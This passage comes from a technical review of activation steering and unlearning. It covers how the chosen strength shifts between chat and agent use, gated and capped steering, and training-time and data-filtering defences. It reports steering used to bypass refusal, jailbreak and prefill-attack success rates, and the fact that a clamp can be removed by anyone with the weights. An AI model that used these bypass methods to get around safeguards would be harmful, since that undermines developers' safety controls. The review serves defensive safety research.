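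Researchers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat, but many models now work as agents that call tools, read the results and continue over several turns. Pinto tested a range of strengths in both settings, with the same steering direction, layer and instructions. In the agent setting, the model also received a format for its reasoning and a set of dummy tools.

The table gives the midpoint of each effect curve. Pinto steered models to bring out the target behaviour in the "induce" rows and to get past refusal in the "bypass" rows. Strengths are comparable within a row but not between models.

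| Model | Condition | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

Three of the five models needed a lower strength as agents, Llama needed a higher one, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. Llama's shift is the weakest of the clear ones. When Pinto left out strengths too high for him to separate steering from random pushes, the interval for Llama's shift ran from −0.03 to +1.59, which includes zero. He also found that his design made shifts to higher strengths harder to detect, so these few models don't show how common each direction is.

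Measuring strength relative to the length of the activations doesn't solve the problem. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting, so the same push was relatively larger. That would move every midpoint to a lower strength, but Llama's moved to a higher one. Pinto also tried to forecast Gemma's shift from measurements made before the sweep. He preregistered a prediction that the midpoint would move to a higher strength, but it moved to a lower one. For now, users have to measure the curve in the setting where they will use the intervention.

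#### Why one strength isn't enough

A common shortcut is to test a single steering strength in both chat and the agent, then divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. A ratio below 1 could mean that steering has a lower maximum effect in the agent, or that it reaches the same maximum at a higher strength.

Suppose the chat curve follows the Hill equation with a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 4. At a strength of 10, the effect is 50% in chat and 40% in the agent, a ratio of 0.8. The table shows two agent curves that fit this measurement.

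| Strength | Chat | Agent with a lower maximum (80%) | Agent with a shifted midpoint (11.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 94% | 75% | 91% |

If the efficacy floor is 90%, the shifted agent can reach it at a higher strength, but the weaker one can't reach it at any strength. A user can't tell which agent they have from a single measurement at strength 10.

The ratio also changes with strength. It rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and fell from 10 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B in the "induce" condition. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It approaches 1 near the top of the curves because both settings are near their maximum. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9 and Qwen's was 1.04 at 53, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

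#### A shift that was really a collapse

Even a full sweep can produce a false shift. In the OLMo-2-7B "induce" case, the curve-fitting program placed the agent's midpoint beyond the point of collapse. At a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the program dropped that strength from the chat curve. It kept that strength in the agent curve because two of the 200 agent answers were coherent.

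Two answers were too few to give a usable error estimate, so the program substituted the smallest error it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight. Pinto excluded this case, although it would have been the largest shift to a higher strength and would have supported his finding that shifts occur in both directions.

#### What a shift does to a chosen strength

The consequences depend on the damage curve as well as the effect curve. The earlier worked example had a steepness of 8, an ED50 of 4 and a TD50 of 12. Requiring at least 90% of the full effect and at most 5% damage gave a chat window of 5.26 to 8.30. Suppose a user chose a strength of 8, near the top of that window, and moving to an agent multiplies the ED50, the TD50 or both by 0.625, roughly the change in Qwen2.5-7B's "induce" condition.

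| What moves | Window in the agent | Damage at a strength of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither curve | 5.26 to 8.30 | 3.8% |
| Effect only | 3.29 to 8.30 | 3.8% |
| Effect and damage | 3.29 to 5.19 | 63% |
| Damage only | None | 63% |

If only the effect curve moves left, the old strength is still safe and the window widens. If only the damage curve moves, the window closes. If both curves move, the agent has a usable window, but the old strength is far above it and does 63% damage.

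Pinto measured the effect and the coherence of the output in both settings, but he didn't measure how damage to capabilities such as mathematics grows with strength, so his results can't show which row applies to a real model. A user who finds that an agent needs less steering has good reason to lower the strength, but still has to measure the damage again.

A shift to the right can make a strength near the low end of the window too weak. In the same example, a strength of 5.5 gives 93% of the full effect in chat. If the effect midpoint rises by 21%, as Llama's did, the same strength gives 74%, well below the floor.

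### New languages and real actions

A steering direction can also lose much of its effect in another language. Bonás and colleagues computed directions from prompts in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, then tested each direction in all five. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction reduced unsafe calls by 44 points on average in its own language but by only 20 in the others. On Hindi prompts, the Hindi direction reduced them by 40 points, and directions from the other languages by about 5. A user who tested only in English could therefore overestimate the effect for Hindi speakers. The capability test was in English only, so the damage in the other languages is unknown.

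The first tests recorded proposed tool calls without running them. A second benchmark ran the tools in simulated environments and let the models continue over several turns. On this benchmark, steering Llama-3.1-8B with a closely related direction at the same strength lowered the share of runs with an unsafe action from 59.5% to 41.5%, but the reduction for Ministral-3-8B was no longer statistically significant.

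### "Safe" strengths that do nothing

The upper edge can also vary greatly between closely related tasks. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, the largest strength that counted as safe ranged from 0 to 8 across two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three programming languages. To count as safe, a strength had to keep every target-language prompt in that language and leave the control prompts unaffected.

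The prompts for the target language already named it, and the model succeeded on all of them without steering, so the test could not show whether steering helped. A safe strength of 0 means that only the unsteered model passed, and a safe strength of 8 means that steering did no visible harm up to that strength.

To test separately whether steering worked, the researchers steered the model on prompts marked as Python and checked whether the most likely next token came from the target language instead. The table shows both results.

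| Model | Language | Largest safe strength | Strengths that switched the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Rust | 8 | None |
| 7B | C# | 0 | None |
| 7B | PHP | 4 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
| 14B | Rust | 0 | None |
| 14B | C# | 2 | None |
| 14B | PHP | 2 | 2, 4 and 8 |

The widest "safe" range is for Rust in the smaller model, but no strength in that range switched the language. Only PHP has a usable window, from 1 to 4 in the smaller model and only at 2 in the larger one. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because they used different prompts and the paper doesn't state that they steered the same components.

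Too much steering can also look like success if a test has no control prompts. In the larger model, all of the C# prompts still produced C# at a strength of 4, but so did all of the control prompts, which should not have.

### What a window report should state

A reader needs the following to judge whether a window applies to a new use:

- **The model:** the exact version and precision, its scores without the intervention, and the baseline from which the report measures damage.
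- **The dose:** the layer, the unit of strength and the tokens that receive the push, in use and in each test.
- **The thresholds:** the efficacy floor and damage limits, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
- **The grid:** every strength tested, and whether an edge of the window is only the edge of the grid.
- **Both curves:** effect and damage at each strength, with sample sizes and intervals, including refusals of harmless requests and success of jailbreaks where safety is at stake.
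- **Collapse:** the share of broken outputs at each strength, and how the scoring treats them.
- **Room for improvement:** how often the unsteered model shows the behaviour that the intervention should change.
- **Controls:** effect and damage for random directions of the same length, and how many directions the researchers tried.
- **Scoring:** who or what judged the answers, and how far the window moves with a different judge.
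- **Setting:** the language, the prompt format, and whether the model was chatting or acting as an agent, with both curves measured again for each new setting.

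## What widens the window?

A method widens the window if it lets a user reach the efficacy floor with less damage. Researchers have tried steering fewer prompts, limiting the size of each push, training the model to tolerate steering, and making unlearning more selective. A better damage score alone doesn't show that a method works, because the damage may have moved to prompts or abilities that the tests don't cover.

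### Acting only when needed

CREST, unlike the refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini, steers only where the text looks unsafe. The check that decides this is a gate. Suppose that steering costs 15 points of accuracy wherever it is active, and that the gate opens on 2% of harmless prompts:

| Harmless prompts | Share | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gate stays shut | 98% | 0 points |
| Gate opens by mistake | 2% | 15 points |
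| All | 100% | 0.3 points |

The gate cuts the average loss to a fiftieth, but the model still loses the full 15 points on prompts that open the gate by mistake. These mistakes may fall mostly on one group of users. If they are mainly nurses' questions about overdoses, the model gets much worse for nurses while its average score barely changes.

A gate also weakens the effect when it misses harmful prompts. If it opens on only 85% of them, no strength can give 90% of the effect. In the earlier worked example with a steepness of 4, no strength gave 90% of the effect with at most 5% damage. With a gate that opens on 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, the effect reaches 90% at a strength of 8.24. Damage at that strength is 18% on the harmless prompts that open the gate but only 0.4% averaged over all harmless prompts, so the intervention now meets the 5% limit. It would also meet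 the limit at any higher strength, because average damage can't exceed 2% even if every harmless prompt that opens the gate gets gibberish in reply. A user therefore needs a separate damage limit for those prompts.

Real gates differ widely in how often they turn steering on for ordinary requests. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov et al., 2024) tested two gates on Llama-2-7b-chat. A simple classifier that uses the model's own activations turned steering on for 20% of the ordinary requests in MT-Bench, so it would cut average damage on such requests only about fivefold. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, turned it on for none of them, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the true error rate could still be almost 5%. Running this second model also roughly doubles the number of parameters. With either gate, steering protected slightly less against jailbreaks than it did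 without one, and it damaged conversation quality much less.

#### Gating single dimensions

Even when a gate opens at the right moment, ordinary steering changes every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, change a number only if it passes two checks:

- **It carries information about the concept.** Its values must differ reliably between examples of wanted and unwanted text. The measure is the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. With 700 examples of each kind, the method keeps numbers for which this probability is below about 39% or above 61%.
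- **Its current value looks unwanted.** The method fits a bell curve to each group of examples and compares them. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread, steering changes it when it is at 1.5 and leaves it alone at 0.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues added these checks to two existing gates. CAST turns steering on when the activation aligns closely enough with a direction that marks unwanted text. DSAS uses a small classifier to scale the steering up or down. For each method, they varied the strength and reported the lowest toxicity achieved with perplexity rising by at most 5% and the average probability of the correct MMLU answer falling by at most 3%.

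| Method | Toxic output, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic output, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| CAST | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Every row meets the same budget, so the results are good evidence that GAPS lowered the damage curve on those two measures. The check on current values contributed most. For DSAS on Gemma, it alone reduced toxicity to 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for the other check alone. Neither check needs training, and both take little computation.

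The damage tests were narrow, though. The best Gemma result lowered MMLU by 2.9%, just under the 3% limit. GAPS steers only the last token of the text so far, so MMLU may understate the damage, as it did for Bhandari and Wade. Fereidouni and colleagues report no tests of long mathematical answers, refusal of harmless requests or resistance to jailbreaks.

#### Clamping features on hazardous text

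Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used a gate to suppress hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B without changing its weights. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that are often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on harmless biology text. In their best version, if any of ten such features exceeds a small threshold, the method sets another feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

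| | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Conditional clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The clamp would meet a WMDP limit of 30%, which RMU misses, but it lowers the MMLU score by 3.6 points. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results into one score, corrected for guessing, which is 0.82 for the clamp and 0.81 for RMU. A user who cares more about general knowledge would still choose RMU.

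The four MMLU subjects are history, geography, human aging and computer science. The clamp can lower a score only when it is on, so any real loss in these subjects must come from the gate opening on harmless questions. None of the four is close to virology, where RMU did most of its hidden damage, so the clamp's effect on virology is unknown. The method also needs an autoencoder, which is expensive to train, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove the clamp.

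### Limiting the push

Because no single strength suits every prompt, In-Distribution Steering (IDS), by Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, calculates a strength for each token at each steered layer. It uses example prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and measures how their activations are spread. It then chooses

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

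Here d is the distance from the centre of the examples, measured relative to their spread in each direction, and ε is the distance that contains 95% of them. If no value of α satisfies the condition, IDS uses the value that brings the activation closest to the examples.

Suppose the examples average 10 in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 2, so that 95% lie between about 6 and 14. IDS would push an activation at 3 by 11 units and one at 12 by only 2, so both end at 14. This addresses overdose by keeping the activation within a range the model normally produces.

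Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 on three writing tasks in six models. IDS had an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.32 and 0.27 for the fixed strengths, where a score of 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour. Its average perplexity was 4.7, slightly worse than the 4.3 and 4.6 for the fixed strengths.

This doesn't show that IDS lowered the damage curve. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength was 1.5 to 4 times that of the weaker fixed setting, so some of its advantage may come from higher strength. On a task meant to make models answer requests they would normally refuse, the fixed strength of 1 did almost as well (0.84 against 0.86) and had lower perplexity in all six models. A full sweep of fixed strengths would show whether any matches IDS.

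Staying within the normal range also doesn't guarantee correct answers. When Vogels and colleagues used IDS to steer models towards correct answers on MMLU, accuracy rose in four models but fell by 28% of its starting value in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 49% in Qwen2.5-7B. Fixed steering changed accuracy much less in those two Qwen models.

#### Capping activations along an assistant direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, limit the push in another way. They asked models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average in the model's ordinary assistant role, and called the resulting direction v the Assistant Axis. Some jailbreaks give the model a harmful role, which moves its activations away from the assistant end of this axis.

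Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for how far the activation extends along this direction:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length one and the minimum τ is 5, an activation that extends 7 along the axis stays the same. One that extends 3 gets a push of 2 to reach the minimum. The size of the push therefore depends on how far the model has drifted.

Lu and colleagues tried different minimums and layer ranges for the cap on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The best settings acted on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings cut harmful answers to 1,100 role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers applied the cap at every token, so it stayed in effect throughout long answers.

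This is some of the best evidence for a usable window in larger models, but whether the window is usable depends on where the safety floor is set. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% cut leaves at least a quarter of the answers harmful. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by adding up the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

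Any hidden damage from capping is most likely in harmless role-play and fiction. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations and requests for a particular literary voice move a model away from the assistant end. Capping would push the model back toward that end in those cases too. The emotional intelligence test covers some of this, but none of the four tests measures whether the model can still write a convincing villain.

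### Preparing the model

Another approach is to train the model so that steering does less damage. In 2024, Stickland and colleagues introduced KL-then-steer. They added randomly chosen steering vectors to Llama-2-7b-chat while training it on ordinary questions, and penalised any difference, measured by KL divergence, between its next-word probabilities and those of the original, unsteered model. They then steered the trained model towards harmlessness.

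In principle, this training could make the model ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues suggest that steering still works on jailbreaks because they look unlike the ordinary questions used in training. If so, steering may work less well on harmful requests that look ordinary.

The next table shows the results. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

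| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prefill attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

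At a strength of 0.75, both steered models resisted attacks equally well, but KL-then-steer reduced the loss on MT-Bench by about a quarter, from 1.86 points to 1.36. The safety effect remained weak, since three-quarters of prefill attacks still succeeded. A model with ordinary safety fine-tuning and no steering resisted jailbreaks better than either steered model and lost only 0.1 points on MT-Bench.

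The advantage of KL-then-steer is that a developer could add a new steering direction without retraining the model. The same trained model also tolerated steering against sycophancy better than the original did.

#### Steering during fine-tuning

In preventative steering, the developer adds a vector to the model's activations during training and removes it before anyone uses the model. If fine-tuning data would teach the model a bad trait, such as making things up, the developer adds the vector for that trait. The model then fits the data with less change to its weights toward the trait.

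Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Fine-tuning without steering raised accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. They then compared preventative steering, applied during training, with ordinary steering, applied afterward, each at the strength that left hallucination at its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with ordinary steering.

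MMLU accuracy held steady at all the preventative strengths tested, while ordinary steering lowered it substantially. So preventative steering moved the damage curve, but it still lowered the score by 14 points on the new facts that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A user who looked only at MMLU would have missed that loss.

Safety can also change when MMLU accuracy barely does. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in any sweep. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded at strengths of 0 and 3.

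| Model | Steering against hallucination | Steering against sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against hallucination made the models much safer on this test, but at least 70% of the hallucination trait remained on Tang and colleagues' scale. They suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that steering mostly countered this. They didn't report how often the models refused harmless prompts, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

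For sycophancy, the results differed by benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B showed no change on HarmBench, but its compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. More runs would be expensive because every strength on the curve requires fine-tuning a new model.

### Making unlearning more selective

Unlearning a fact often damages others that resemble it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, show this with a small Llama model. The weight changes that make it forget that Paris is the capital of France weaken its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. Most of the model's activity when it processes a sentence stating the Paris fact is about capitals, countries or grammar in general, and only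 a small part is specific to Paris.

Their method removes the general part before it changes any weights. A weight update is roughly the product of two lists of numbers, the activations entering a part of the model and the gradients, which show how its output should change. CIR works in three steps:

1. Collect activations and gradients over the whole forget set.
2. Find the directions they have in common: the average, plus the 24 main directions of variation for activations and 36 for gradients.
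3. Subtract the parts that lie along those directions, then calculate the update from what remains.

This resembles directional ablation but acts on the training signal. If removing the shared part reduces the damage, entanglement must have caused some of it.

Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on other facts from the same field. The drop in accuracy that remained after this attack was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best older method in biosecurity, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity, even though the researchers let the older methods do 30 times as much damage. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had almost no lasting effect. CIR took about two seconds of computing per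 fact.

In 50 other runs, unlearning that happened before the loss had risen by 0.1% mostly survived the attack, but the attack could undo later unlearning. A dose that raises the loss further would therefore do more damage without making the removal more durable. The 0.1% figure came from trial and error in these experiments, so it may not apply to other models.

CIR appears to lower the damage curve and make unlearning last longer, which the single-layer edits to Qwen3-8B did not achieve. But a rise in average loss is a coarse measure of damage, and a model trained with RMU passed similar general tests while losing nearly half of its answers to related biology questions. Sondej and Yang removed only a few hundred facts with CIR, and they expect it to work less well on tendencies such as deceptiveness, because these may depend on the common directions that CIR protects.

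#### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first trained an ordinary model to give almost exactly the same outputs as one that had never seen the unwanted data. The trained model still relearned the unwanted skill quickly, so its weights must have kept something that its outputs didn't show. A randomly initialised student trained on the same outputs relearned much more slowly.

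A full retraining is expensive, so their method, UNDO, partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from scratch. A larger α made the model harder to retrain on the unwanted skill but needed more computing to repair. In small models trained on languages or arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

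The results on WMDP were less clear. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. If so, more computing would reduce the damage, but they didn't test this on WMDP. The method makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a model, because it then requires little extra computing.

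### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Developers can avoid the trade-off that comes with interventions after training by removing hazardous text from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. A keyword list flagged documents related to biological threats, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, over ten times as many as models protected after training. No loss in unrelated abilities was observed.

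That result doesn't cover related abilities, such as harmless biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this trade-off using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. They varied the filter's strictness, removing between 3% and 50% of the training text. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens damaged biology less than removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

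Filtering therefore still has a window, but finding it takes much more compute because each point on Rathi and Radford's curve required training a new model. A developer also can't adjust the dose afterwards. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information it is given. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool.
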